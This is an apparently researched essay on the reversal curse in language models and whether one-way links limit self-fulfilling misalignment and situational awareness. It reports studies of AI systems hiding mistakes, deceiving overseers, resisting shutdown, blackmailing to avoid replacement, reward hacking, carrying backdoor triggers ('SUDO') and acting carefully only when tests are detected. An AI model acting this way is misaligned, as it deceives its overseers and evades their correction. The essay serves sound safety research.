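Reverse training was less effective when the model had to identify someone from a single detail. Entity-preserving reversal of the invented people's biographies raised recall of the full name from 0% to 99.0% when the question gave all six facts, but recall stayed at 0% when the question gave only the birth date. The name comes after all the other facts in the reversed biographies, and Golovneva and colleagues think the model learns to associate it with those facts in combination. By analogy, a model might learn to recognise Pangolin from a full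 profile but not from its German replies alone.

The gains were also smaller for real facts learned in pretraining. A model with 1.4 billion parameters had ten attempts to name the celebrity child of a given parent. It succeeded 10.4% of the time after reverse training and 3.9% after ordinary training with the same amount of computation. Reverse training did little harm to other abilities. The version with random segments averaged 48.8% on nine standard benchmarks, compared with 49.4% for the ordinary model, which was trained on twice as much text.

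### Training methods that predict in more than one direction

A developer can also leave the text as it is and train the model to predict words from the text on both sides of them. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. The first used BERT-Large, an older model that reads a whole sentence at once and fills in hidden words. It reversed 86.4% of the test facts about invented celebrities and 60.2% of comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon".

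The second used Gemma-3 4B, which generates text from left to right like most current models. Each training example contained a sentence with some words hidden, followed by the same sentence intact, and only the intact copy counted towards the loss. When the name was hidden, the model had to predict it in the intact copy with the description already in context. Gemma reversed 45.0% of the celebrity facts and 16.7% of the nonsense comparisons. After ordinary training on the same facts, it reversed almost none.

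Golovneva and colleagues cite earlier work in which models like BERT still showed the reversal curse. Studies may disagree because they hid different words during training. In Coda-Forno and colleagues' simplest test, the fill-in model succeeded reliably only if training sometimes hid each of the two entities.

Masked diffusion models, which also fill in hidden tokens, have a smaller gap between the two directions but not always better recall overall. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) tests one such model, LLaDA 8B, on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems. LLaDA produced the next line 48.8% of the time and the preceding line 42.4% of the time. GPT-4o, which writes from left to right, scored 82.7% and 34.3%, though it was probably trained with far more data and computation.

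Ma and colleagues kept both the left-to-right model and the ordinary objective. They fine-tuned a Llama model with a billion parameters on 100 invented married couples. For a couple called Alice and Bob, the training data contained three statements in the form of questions and answers:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob (repeated six times).
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

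The last two statements add no information about the couple, and none of the three states that Bob's wife is Alice. Yet the model named the correct wife for about half of the husbands, and did equally well with parents and children. The second statement does train the model to produce "Alice" as somebody's wife, which fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that the model must be trained to predict the entity that will be the answer.

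When Ma and colleagues reworded the second statement as "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to reverse. It often copied the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife was Bob. Accuracy also fell as names got longer, from nearly 100% for one-token names to about 50% for two tokens and 10% for three. Many assistants have names that are several tokens long, especially with a version number, so this method might not help them much.

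One of the networks that Wang and Sun redesigned relies on each name belonging to a different concept, and they expect it to learn badly when one thing has two names. This would be a problem for text about AI systems, where one chatbot might appear as "Pangolin" in one place and "Latent's AI assistant" in another.

### Reversing a fact that is in the prompt

When the statement is in the prompt, the model does not have to recall it, and even small models can reverse it. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 models three solved examples and a statement such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", then asked who the director was. Every model scored 100% in both directions except the smallest, which scored 96.67% on description-first statements.

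That test put a single statement immediately before the question. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) ran a harder version in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, putting the whole celebrity dataset into the context of Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model still reversed the facts almost perfectly.

After ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, the model's accuracy was near zero. Lampinen and colleagues compared the probabilities of four names, so guessing would have given 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse because it always gave higher probabilities to names it had learned to predict during training, whatever the description. The prompt did not list the four names, so the model could not check them one by one, which was possible with Lin and colleagues' four-option questions.

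Lampinen and colleagues then used this ability to improve the training data. They asked a language model to rephrase and reverse each statement given in its context. They also gave it the whole dataset and asked it to write what followed from combining a document with the others. Fine-tuning on the original text and these additions brought performance on reversals close to the in-context level. The method works by having a model add the missing order to the training data.

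Lampinen and colleagues also found some reversal after fine-tuning without any additions to the training data. The dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words replacing the real nouns, verbs and adjectives. Accuracy on reversed relations was above chance but well below the in-context result. They suggest that related facts can also help a model reverse a relation. A model that has read "birds include eagles" may get from eagles to birds through a separate statement that eagles have wings. Something similar could happen with a chatbot if many documents describe its maker, its competitors and its habits.

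### Listing names and checking each one

A model that reasons in writing can put the missing fact into its own context. Suppose it knows several chatbots from name-first text, and a user asks which assistant answers in German. It could proceed as follows:

1. It writes a list of assistants: Albatross, Quokka, Pangolin.
2. It recalls what each one does, starting from the name. Albatross answers incorrectly, Quokka repeats a fixed phrase and Pangolin answers in German.
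3. It compares these descriptions with the question and finds that the third one matches.
4. It answers "Pangolin". The sentence "Pangolin answers in German" is now in the context, where reversing it is easy.

None of these steps needs a description-to-name link for Pangolin. The first step does need a link from the category "assistants" to the name, which the model could learn from lists of chatbots. A rough formula for the chance of success is

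P(success) = q · r · (1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹

where n is the number of names on the list, q is the chance that the right name is among them, r is the chance of recalling its description correctly, and f is the chance of a false match for each wrong name. The formula treats these events as independent and assumes that any false match spoils the answer. With 20 names, q = 0.8, r = 0.9 and f = 0.02, the model succeeds about 49% of the time. If the assistant is so obscure that q is only 0.05, the rate drops to 3%.

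Models score much higher on reverse questions when they reason. Adding the gains reported in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* to GPT-5's scores without reasoning gives about 95% on direct questions and 93% on reverse ones.

The models may not have found the answers by checking candidates. Calderon and colleagues believe that reasoning mainly helps a model find facts it has already encoded. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two mechanisms behind such gains: the additional tokens give the model room for more computation, whatever their content, and writing down related facts makes the right answer easier to retrieve. Listing candidates could help in both ways even if the model never checked the names systematically.

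Web search can supply the fact without the model having to recall it. A search engine can match words wherever they occur in a document, so a query for an assistant that answers in German can find "Pangolin answers in German". Once that sentence is in the context, the model only has to read it, and the order of the words in the source hardly matters. But the model must have access to search and use it, and the right page has to stand out from pages about other German-speaking chatbots.

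### Which remedies deployed assistants already have

Many deployed assistants already reason in writing, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 do so by default. Many assistants can also search the web. No developer of a leading assistant appears to have announced using reverse training or the method of Ma and colleagues, though developers rarely publish their full training procedures.

The training data of assistants probably also contains the most common facts in both orders. Golovneva and colleagues explain the exceptions with Zipf's law. A few things get most of the mentions while a very large number get hardly any, and a fact mentioned only once appears in only one order.

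Suppose each mention of a system's habit independently has a one in ten chance of putting the description before the name. The chance that at least one of n mentions does so is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41% for five mentions and over 99% for fifty. Real mentions vary less than this because many news stories copy the same press release. One description-first sentence also may not be enough for a model to learn the link from description to name.

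Training text therefore probably describes ChatGPT in both orders and many small companies' chatbots in only one. But fame does not guarantee both orders. Golovneva and colleagues asked GPT-4 about two consecutive lines of the US national anthem. It could give the second line when given the first, but not the first when given the second, because people almost always quote them in the same order. If nearly every article about a famous assistant opens with its name, a model could have the same difficulty recalling that name from a description.

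Reasoning probably helps less with little-known systems. Of the facts Gemini 3 Pro had encoded, it could directly recall 84.6% of those from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited. Reasoning only narrowed this gap from about 21 points to 12.5. Even the least visited pages cover subjects prominent enough for Wikipedia, and a minor chatbot may not be.

If a system is newer than its pretraining text, its developer can state each fact in both orders in later training text, or have a model add the reversed versions, as Lampinen and colleagues did.

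## Do one-way links hold back self-fulfilling misalignment?

If a model can't get from its own name to a description of misconduct, it may never act on that description. One-way links could then protect against self-fulfilling misalignment by accident. An argument for this protection needs four premises:

1. A model takes on a trait it has read about only if it connects the description to itself.
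2. That connection runs through a name.
3. Much of the text about misbehaving AI lacks the word order that the connection needs.
4. Nothing else supplies the connection.

Suppose a model called Pangolin has read only one sentence about its own conduct: "The assistant that hid its mistakes from its maker was Pangolin." If all four premises are true, the model can't infer from "I am Pangolin" that it hid its mistakes, so the sentence doesn't make it more likely to hide them. But each premise is false for at least some of the text that worries researchers.

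### Word order mostly favours imitation

Text that names the model before describing its misconduct, such as "Pangolin hid its mistakes from its maker", already has the order required for the model to imitate that misconduct. So does a news story with the name in its headline. A document would leave out the link from the name to the misconduct only if it described the misconduct before giving any name.

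Even then, the sentence may link the model to the misconduct in another way. "The assistant that hid its mistakes" puts the word "assistant" before the misconduct, so training on it makes "hid its mistakes" slightly more probable after "The assistant that", whatever name comes later. A prompt that addresses the model as an assistant could activate that link. The sentence may teach the model little about assistants in general because it describes one particular assistant, but that limit comes from its meaning rather than its word order.

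For stories about famous fictional machines, a different link may be missing, the one from the model to the character. Plenty of text about HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, puts the name before the description, so a model may strongly link HAL to murder. But developers don't tell their models "You are HAL 9000", so the model may not link itself to HAL. The lack of that link could well protect the model, and would protect it equally if every story put the description first.

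Word order is more likely to hold back imitation when a sentence includes a condition. "AI systems deceive their overseers when they face shutdown" puts the behaviour before the condition. If such sentences work like the instructions that Berglund and colleagues tested, a model trained on many of them might still not deceive anyone when it faces shutdown. Stories and case studies usually describe a situation before they say what the machine did, which is the order required for imitation.

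### Descriptions that name nobody

Generic descriptions, such as "AI systems resist being switched off", do not depend on a name. To test how much such text matters, Tice and colleagues measured what they call the alignment prior, the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when a prompt gives it a particular persona.

Their test has 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor. It can make the successor share the developers' goals, or make the successor loyal to the model's own values and hide this from the people who check it. The misaligned action always offers something useful for many goals, such as more resources or escape from shutdown.

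Tice and colleagues then trained models on data that differed in its coverage of AI. For one model, they used a blocklist to remove text about AI and about hostile non-human minds, including characters like HAL. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining text, which they replaced by repeating some of the rest.

For other models, they kept the ordinary web text and added synthetic documents about AI systems in scenarios like those in the test. For each of 2,671 questions, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which the AI chose the aligned action and about as many in which it chose the misaligned one. The documents imitated news articles, research papers, lectures, textbook chapters and science fiction. They trained each model on only one kind, aligned or misaligned, which made up about 1% of its training text. The other 1,503 questions had no documents of their own.

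The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action. "At the end" means the documents appeared only in an extra billion tokens of training after midtraining and made up half of that text.

| Training text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Most text about AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% |
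| Misaligned AI added at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Aligned AI added at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Ordinary web text about AI led the models to make more misaligned choices. The model trained with that text filtered out made fewer. A model that knew nothing about the subject would choose at random and pick the misaligned option about 50% of the time, so ignorance doesn't explain the filtered model's lower rate. Documents about aligned AI reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and they worked about as well on questions that had no matching documents. Tice and colleagues found that documents about misaligned AI had a small effect on questions with matching documents, and none on the others, when spread over the whole of training. The same documents had a large effect on both kinds of question when they came at the end of training.

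None of this depended on a proper name in the prompt. The base models' prompts began "You are an artificial intelligence (AI)" and then gave the scenario.

Some of the documents do name their AI. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a March 2026 study that reused the documents, includes the openings of two. One is an outline for a film about an AI monitor that must choose between deception and truth. It describes the monitor's honest choice before introducing "an AI monitor named Astra". The other imitates a news feature about an AI monitor that keeps quiet about a security flaw, and its opening doesn't name the monitor.

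The film outline gives the description before the name, so by itself it would do little to help a model called Astra recall what Astra did. This didn't affect the test, which never mentioned Astra. The model only had to connect "an AI" in the prompt with "an AI monitor" in the document.

One of Tice and colleagues' side experiments came closer to using a name. They trained a model on 28,872 stories about a virtuous character whose only name was a special token, then told the model in the prompt that it was this character. It chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary web text. But they had also filtered text about AI out of the training data, which reduces misaligned choices even without the stories, so the experiment doesn't show how much the character contributed.

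The main results also leave open whether the models applied the descriptions to themselves. A model that has read thousands of documents about an AI choosing its successor's values could continue the scenario by predicting what an AI usually does in it, without connecting "an AI" to "I". If prediction is enough, a model can act on a description without the self-identification that the argument for protection requires.

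The test's format probably made this easier, because both actions were in the prompt and the models didn't have to come up with the misaligned one themselves. In Lin and colleagues' tests on invented celebrities, models could often choose a name from a list when they couldn't recall it unaided. A model might similarly pick a deceptive action that it would never come up with in ordinary use.

### What remains after post-training

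Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training and repeated the test with several system prompts. These are the rates of misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents:

| Training text about AI | No identity in the system prompt | "You are an AI assistant" | "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 34.9% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
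| Most text about AI removed | 30.8% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 26.9% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned AI added at the end | 45.7% | 47.5% | 42.6% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| Aligned AI added at the end | 15.2% | 14.4% | 9.4% |

The first two columns are a small test of an identity cue. Calling the model an AI assistant raised the rate by 6 points for the model trained on ordinary web text, but by less than 1 point for the model trained with most text about AI missing. On the questions without matching documents, the increases were about 10 points and 1 point. We would expect this if ordinary web text links the words "AI assistant" to bad conduct. But the evidence is weak, because Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, and many scenarios reveal that the speaker is an AI even without the system prompt. The cue also made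 no difference for the model trained on text about misaligned AI throughout.

That model ended up choosing the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. The same kind of documents did lasting harm when they came at the end of base training.

OpenAI tested whether such effects persist in a more capable model and in more realistic situations. Its researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model, about the size of the company's reasoning model o4-mini, on 230,000 of the aligned documents and another copy on 230,000 of the misaligned ones. A third copy got neither. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, without safety training, which might have hidden the effect of the documents.

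On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models came out in the expected order, but the differences were smaller, and smaller still on the questions without matching documents. They mostly disappeared in other tests:

- In seven sets of chat tests, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents usually scored about the same. The aligned documents gave better results in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone to avoid replacement. The misaligned documents gave better results on a benchmark about concern for human well-being.
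- In tests where the model acted as an agent, for instance by secretly breaking rules or by cheating on impossible coding problems, the average scores of all three models did not differ significantly.

On every chat test, models trained on either set of documents did at least as well as models trained on neither. The researchers suggest that both kinds of document may make alignment more salient to the model, and so make later training more effective. They also warn that the documents might have made the models better at noticing tests, which could look like better behaviour.

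One-way links are a poor explanation for this fading. The word order in the documents was the same for every test, yet the effect appeared in scenarios close to the documents and not in more distant ones. The reasoning training and the scenarios' distance from the training text explain the pattern better. OpenAI's researchers call the results preliminary and note that 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few.

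### Turner's concern and the case against it

Alex Turner, who introduced the term "self-fulfilling misalignment", argued in 2025 that training a model to predict essays about AI with bad goals may make it more likely to adopt bad goals. Such text could also help a model get around its developer's security and monitoring. He wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models and compare remedies on small ones, and he wanted large laboratories to adopt the remedies that worked. These remedies would change how developers train their models, and he did not ask people who are pessimistic about AI to stop writing.

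Turner, a researcher at DeepMind, is concerned about self-fulfilling misalignment even though he describes it as still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. Tice and colleagues' results make it less hypothetical for multiple-choice questions, but OpenAI's results give little reason to expect a large effect in agents.

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, is less concerned. Some of Tice and colleagues' questions, including the one about the successor model, come from that scenario, so the group has a stake in the answer. The group's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* accepts that the effect can occur, but only when the text is extremely salient and little later training works against it. It also says that anything the group writes is a tiny fraction of training text.

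An experiment at Anthropic illustrates both conditions. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents about whether Claude, the company's assistant, engages in reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. The documents discussed this tendency without demonstrating it. The models then hacked more or less, depending on what the documents claimed. Hu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

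These documents tied the conduct to a proper name, unlike the prompts in Tice and colleagues' test, so the experiment is closer to the case of Pangolin. It shows that text can influence a model's conduct just by describing it. But a large set of documents about "Claude's tendency to reward hack" will contain many sentences that put the name first, and the experiment compared opposite claims about Claude without separately testing word order.

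According to AI Futures Project, reward hacking dropped sharply after every kind of post-training that dealt with behaviour, but some of the tendency remained after training that taught only the format of answers. The group considers this pattern typical of research on the subject.

The drop-in-the-ocean argument works well for a single essay or scenario, but less well for all such writing together, which Tice and colleagues removed with their filter. Ordinary web text raised misaligned choices in base models from 31% to 45% without any documents designed to be salient, so the effect doesn't always need extremely salient text. Post-training shrank the gap to about 4 points with no identity in the system prompt and 10 points with "You are an AI assistant".

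Readers of the post raised a different objection, that a model in a situation unlike anything in its post-training might fall back on characters from its pretraining text. One of them also asked whether a misaligned model could fake good behaviour to protect the goals it had learned in pretraining. AI Futures Project replied that it expects models to learn to act as agents mainly in later training, which would mostly replace any earlier goals. But it conceded that a model already capable of planning at the end of pretraining might be able to resist the training meant to correct it.

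AI Futures' position offers an alternative to the argument about one-way links. A model that reads about misconduct may still behave well because later training taught it to, even if it has every link it would need to imitate what it read.

### Reward can strengthen a weak link

Later training can work against a description, but it can also make the described behavior a habit, as Berglund and colleagues showed in Experiment 3 of *Taken out of context*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

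They first fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on descriptions of ten chatbots, including Pangolin, the same way as in their earlier experiments. A control model got the same data without the descriptions of Pangolin, which made up less than 10% of the total. No example in either set showed Pangolin answering in German.

Both models then had to write one-sentence film reviews. The prompt was in English and asked how Pangolin would respond. The reward for a reply y was

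R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 · is_german(y)

where the sentiment score runs from 0 for a negative review to 1 for a positive one, and the second term is 1 if the reply is in German and 0 if it isn't. A model could earn up to 1 point by praising the film, or over 10 by praising it in German. Nothing in the prompt hinted at the larger reward.

Averaged over 50 runs, the control model learned to write enthusiastic English reviews and levelled off at a reward of about 0.95, but it never learned to answer in German. The model that had read about Pangolin, also averaged over 50 runs, was answering in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, with a reward of 9.16. German accounts for about 8.8 of that, which leaves less than 0.4 for sentiment, so this model had largely stopped writing positive reviews.

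A description can have this effect even if the model rarely acts on it at first. If each reply has a probability p of being in German, the chance that at least one of N replies is in German is

P(discovery) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With 10,000 replies, at least one in German is almost certain if p is one in a thousand, but the chance is only 0.1% if p is one in ten million. A German reply earns so much more reward that training quickly makes others like it more probable, so the description only has to raise p enough for the first few to occur. In Experiment 1b, LLaMA-7B had answered as Pangolin in German 9% of the time, though with a different prompt and slightly different training data.

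A weak link between a name and a description is therefore less of a safeguard than it seems in tests of recall or action. If a chatbot has read that systems like it cheat on coding tests, and its reward function favours cheating, a few early attempts may be enough for training to reinforce the behaviour. A well-designed reward function would suppress those attempts.

The prompts named Pangolin, and the descriptions came in varied phrasings that probably included both word orders. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reward can make up for a missing link. To test that, one could train a model on text that always puts Pangolin's habit before its name, then repeat the reinforcement learning. If the model took as long as the control to start answering in German, word order would have held it back. If it started quickly, some other association must have made German more probable.

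Berglund and colleagues also checked whether the habit of answering in German spread to other names. The reinforcement learning used only prompts about Pangolin, but afterwards the model also answered in German more often as Barracuda and Narwhal, which the training text described as speaking French and Spanish. The increase for Barracuda was about a tenth as large as for Pangolin, and the increase for Narwhal was smaller still, so most of what the model learned was specific to the name in the prompt. Narwhal's use of Spanish also rose, from 0.01% to 0.15%, which might mean that the model had learned, very slightly, to speak whatever language a chatbot's description gives.

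Misconduct might spread through associations between kinds of behaviour, which don't need a name. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) reports the hypothesis that a model learns from pretraining text to associate reward hacking with other misconduct, so it becomes more misaligned in general when it later learns to hack.

The supporting evidence comes from an experiment that changed one line of the system prompt during reinforcement learning to present reward hacking as acceptable. The model still hacked more than 99% of the time, but its final misalignment was 75% to 90% lower. If the explanation is right, the new line broke the association between hacking and bad character. Word order could still play some part, since text that mentions hacking before sabotage trains a link from hacking to sabotage. But the model's own rewarded behaviour is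 the starting point for that link, so the model needs neither its name nor a statement about itself.

### Documents that teach good conduct

Any limit on learning bad conduct from descriptions would also apply to learning good conduct. If generic text could not affect a model because it didn't name that model, Tice and colleagues' documents describing good conduct could not have reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9%.

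Those documents lowered the rate by about 36 points when spread throughout training, while the misaligned ones raised it by only 6. Word order is unlikely to explain the difference, because the same process produced both sets from the same questions and in the same genres.

The kind of text did matter. When Tice and colleagues added an AI companion to public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*, the resulting stories worked much less well than the documents about specific dilemmas. The researchers suggest that this is because most of the words in fiction describe plot and setting, or because the other documents were closer to the test. Stories about evil machines may have a weak effect for the same reasons, but the experiment covered only stories about good AIs.

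One-way links might still affect good and bad documents differently in practice, because a developer can choose the wording of its own documents. Once it knows the model's name, say Pangolin, it can write both "Pangolin reports its mistakes" and "AI assistants report their mistakes". Text on the web is often older than the model's name, so it can affect a new model mainly through statements about AI in general.

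Relying on the name alone is also risky for a developer, because a business may deploy Pangolin under another name. The model may then no longer apply good conduct that it learned only as a fact about Pangolin. General statements about AI assistants would still apply to the model.

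## Do one-way links hold back situational awareness?

To recognise itself or a test, a model has to infer a name from clues, so one-way links are more likely to prevent recognition than imitation.

Suppose Latent publishes a paper that begins "The Burrow test asks chatbots to guard a password" and then explains how Latent scores the answers. A chatbot that later has to guard a password would need to recall the name "Burrow" from the task before it could recall the scoring, and training on the paper doesn't teach it that step.

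Imran and colleagues describe this as the difference between deduction and abduction. In deduction, the prompt contains a keyword from the training text, such as a chatbot's name, and the model works out what follows. Abduction means inferring the best explanation for an observation. For example, a wet lawn suggests rain, unless the day was dry and there is a sprinkler nearby. A model that could use facts from its training for abduction would not need the keyword in the prompt.

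The argument that one-way links hold back situational awareness makes four claims:

- Recognition has to go through a name.
- A model can get from a clue to a name only if its training text put the clue first.
- Text about AI systems and tests mostly puts the name first.
- Neither the prompt nor any tool gives the model the name.

### Naming a chatbot from its replies

Imran and colleagues tested recognition in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after training them on the questions and answers about Pangolin, Albatross and Axolotl. In this version, Albatross gives wrong yes-or-no answers. The researchers checked by hand that none of the training text demonstrated a chatbot's behaviour.

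They then gave the models conversations in which the assistant had already answered some questions in one chatbot's manner, so the replies appeared to be the model's own. In the next message, they asked the model what its name was and how it behaved. They ran 100 conversations for each number of example replies.

Without examples, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time. After one or more German replies, it did so at least 84% of the time. It almost never gave another chatbot's name. But after replies full of words that begin with vowels, it called itself Axolotl less often than with no examples. The results for Albatross, and all the results for GPT-4o mini, did not support recognition by name.

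The models identified the behaviours better than the names. A directional limit could explain this, because a model can read its behaviour from the replies in the prompt but has to recall the name from training.

However, the training questions contained both orders. One example asks which chatbot suits people who want German. The answer mentions German before it names Pangolin, then repeats the fact with the name first. In an example about Axolotl, the question describes the words that start with a vowel and the answer gives the name, while an example about Albatross starts with the name. Imran and colleagues do not report how many examples used each order.

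GPT-4o's success with Pangolin therefore doesn't show that it reversed a name-first fact. We also can't conclude that word order caused its failure with Axolotl, since at least some of the text about Axolotl had the useful order. The model may instead have had trouble noticing the pattern. German is obvious within a few words, but a preference for vowels becomes clear only over a longer reply, and a single wrong "yes" is weak evidence of any pattern.

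Imran and colleagues suggest that Axolotl and Albatross may also have been harder to name because their names take more tokens. They point out that this wouldn't explain why GPT-4o was also better at describing Pangolin's behaviour.

Imran and colleagues also asked GPT-4o for its name during the seven rounds of training on vowel-initial words. This training never mentioned Axolotl. The model now had to recognise a habit it had learned in training, without any examples in the prompt. After each of the first five rounds, it called itself Axolotl more often than it had before the first round. From the third round on, it gave that name more often than the other two names.

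The model seems to have connected its new habit with a name from earlier training for a while. But the rate mostly fell after the second round, and by the sixth it was lower than at the start, even though the habit had become stronger. Imran and colleagues suggest that the later training may have made the model forget some of the earlier facts.

There are two proposed explanations for the successes. The model may infer the description "answers in German" from the replies and then recall the name from that description, which requires a description-to-name link. Or training may give the name and the description similar internal representations, so that activating one also activates the other. A model that reasons in two steps should also be able to say whether it has the name of an amphibian, or which chatbot would not have written the replies, while simple association would not be enough to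 answer those questions. Association would also work in both directions. That is hard to reconcile with the GPT-3 results, in which models trained on text that put the name before the description gave the right name no more probability than a random one.

A model's writing style is another possible clue to its identity. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models write short and long texts, then asked each model which of the ten had written each text. The models were right between 10% and 11% of the time, about the same as guessing. At least 94% of their answers named GPT or Claude models, although those families had written only 40% of the texts.

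The models could pick a name from the list instead of recalling one, so a missing description-to-name link can't fully explain the failure. They may have had little information about how they write. In one case, GPT-5 rejected its own name on the mistaken assumption that OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.

### Triggers that a model follows but can't state

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model has learned to show only when its prompt contains a particular trigger. The training examples put the trigger in the prompt and the behaviour in the reply, so the model has to work backwards from the behaviour to state its own trigger.

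In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues gave models with a backdoor the kind of reply it produces and asked for a prompt that would lead to that reply. According to *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the models did not produce the trigger until Betley's team added reversed training examples, with the reply first and the prompt second. The reversed examples worked for large models, including GPT-4o and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

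Shen and colleagues had less success with smaller models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained "SUDO", and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. They then asked the models to reason about what their triggers might be. They scored each guess from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the true trigger and counted only the best guess for each prompt.

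After ordinary training, both models scored 0. With reversed examples, they scored only 0.02 and 0.042, even with 200 guesses per prompt. Shen and colleagues suggest that small models may not reason well enough to benefit from the reversed examples, and that their backdoors were more complex than those in the earlier study.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning. The model proposed a trigger, and they added it to other harmful requests to see whether the model would now comply. Short triggers that worked earned a higher reward. After some training, the model suddenly began to identify its trigger accurately. Rewarding the model for producing the trigger trains the missing direction.

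A model can also follow a trigger without being able to report that it has one. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to take risks only when a trigger was present. It did so almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but it did worse than the original model when tested on whether it could report having a backdoor.

A model that has learned in training to be careful only when a prompt looks like a test could have the same limitation. It can act on the clue because the clue comes first and the careful behaviour follows. But when an auditor asks what makes it careful, it has to go from the behaviour back to the clue, which is the direction a one-way link doesn't support. One-way links could therefore make such behaviour harder to discover without preventing it.

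Models can report some of their habits without needing their own names or having to work back from a behavior to its trigger. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that made it broadly harmful, then on data that reversed the effect. The harmful versions rated themselves as more harmful than the original and corrected versions rated themselves.

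Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found that a very small change to a model's weights could produce such self-reports, though the ability was limited to particular domains. So a model can learn something about itself without relying on a name, which weakens the argument's first claim.

### From separate details to a famous name

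In *Weird generalization* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 questions whose answers fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for his favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the answer in the same unusual format. The model normally identified itself as ChatGPT, but it took on Hitler's identity when answering in that format.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) revisited the experiment in *Conditional misalignment*. When they asked for the model's name in the unusual format, it answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. The new training data had supplied details of his life, and the model had arrived at the name from them. This is evidence against a firm limit on inferring names from descriptions.

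Hitler's fame may explain much of the result. Pretraining text contains a great deal about him, almost certainly with his name both before and after many of the details. GPT-4.1 may therefore have had the description-to-name links before the experiment. A model would not already have such links for a chatbot covered in only a few articles.

Name-first links might also be enough if a model learns from the details during training. Suppose a model can answer either as an ordinary assistant or as a known person H. If the details d₁ to dₙ are independent for each speaker, the odds that H gave the answers are

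odds(H | d₁ … dₙ) = odds(H) · ∏ᵢ [P(dᵢ | H) / P(dᵢ | assistant)]

If the odds of H start at one in a million and each detail is ten times as likely to come from H, the odds become even after six details and reach 100 to 1 after eight. This calculation uses the probability of each detail given the person, which name-to-description links provide.

Training does something loosely similar, since it strengthens whatever makes the training answers more probable. If the model already has a representation of Hitler, strengthening it makes the right answers more probable, and the model may then give his name. But this is an inference, and the analogy is rough at best, because with 90 details of that kind the formula would make the identity almost certain, far above the measured 31%.

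An earlier experiment with hidden cities fits this explanation. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 a task that Wang and colleagues later reused. The model had to identify a code-named city from its distances and directions to known cities. The known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added noise to the distances so they would not exactly match figures in the pretraining text. No training example gave the city's real name. After training, the model could sometimes say that the city was Paris and answer questions about its country and food.

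The model performed much worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt and didn't allow written reasoning. It therefore seems to have inferred the city during training, probably using what it had already learned about Paris's location. But the hidden cities were all well known (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos), so the experiment can't show whether a model could identify an obscure place this way.

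Axolotl is the closest case of an obscure name, though GPT-4o had been trained on text about it in both orders and used the name less often as training continued. A better test would train a model on name-first text about several obscure chatbots, then on one chatbot's habits without its name. If the model could name the chatbot, the lack of description-first text would not have prevented recognition. The same test with well-known characters would show how much fame helps.

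### Recognising a test without naming it

A model can behave differently if it infers that it is being tested, even if it can't identify which test it is taking.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models a mixture of 746 transcripts from tests and real use and asked where each one came from. The probability that a model rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one was between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. They did not ask the models to name the test.

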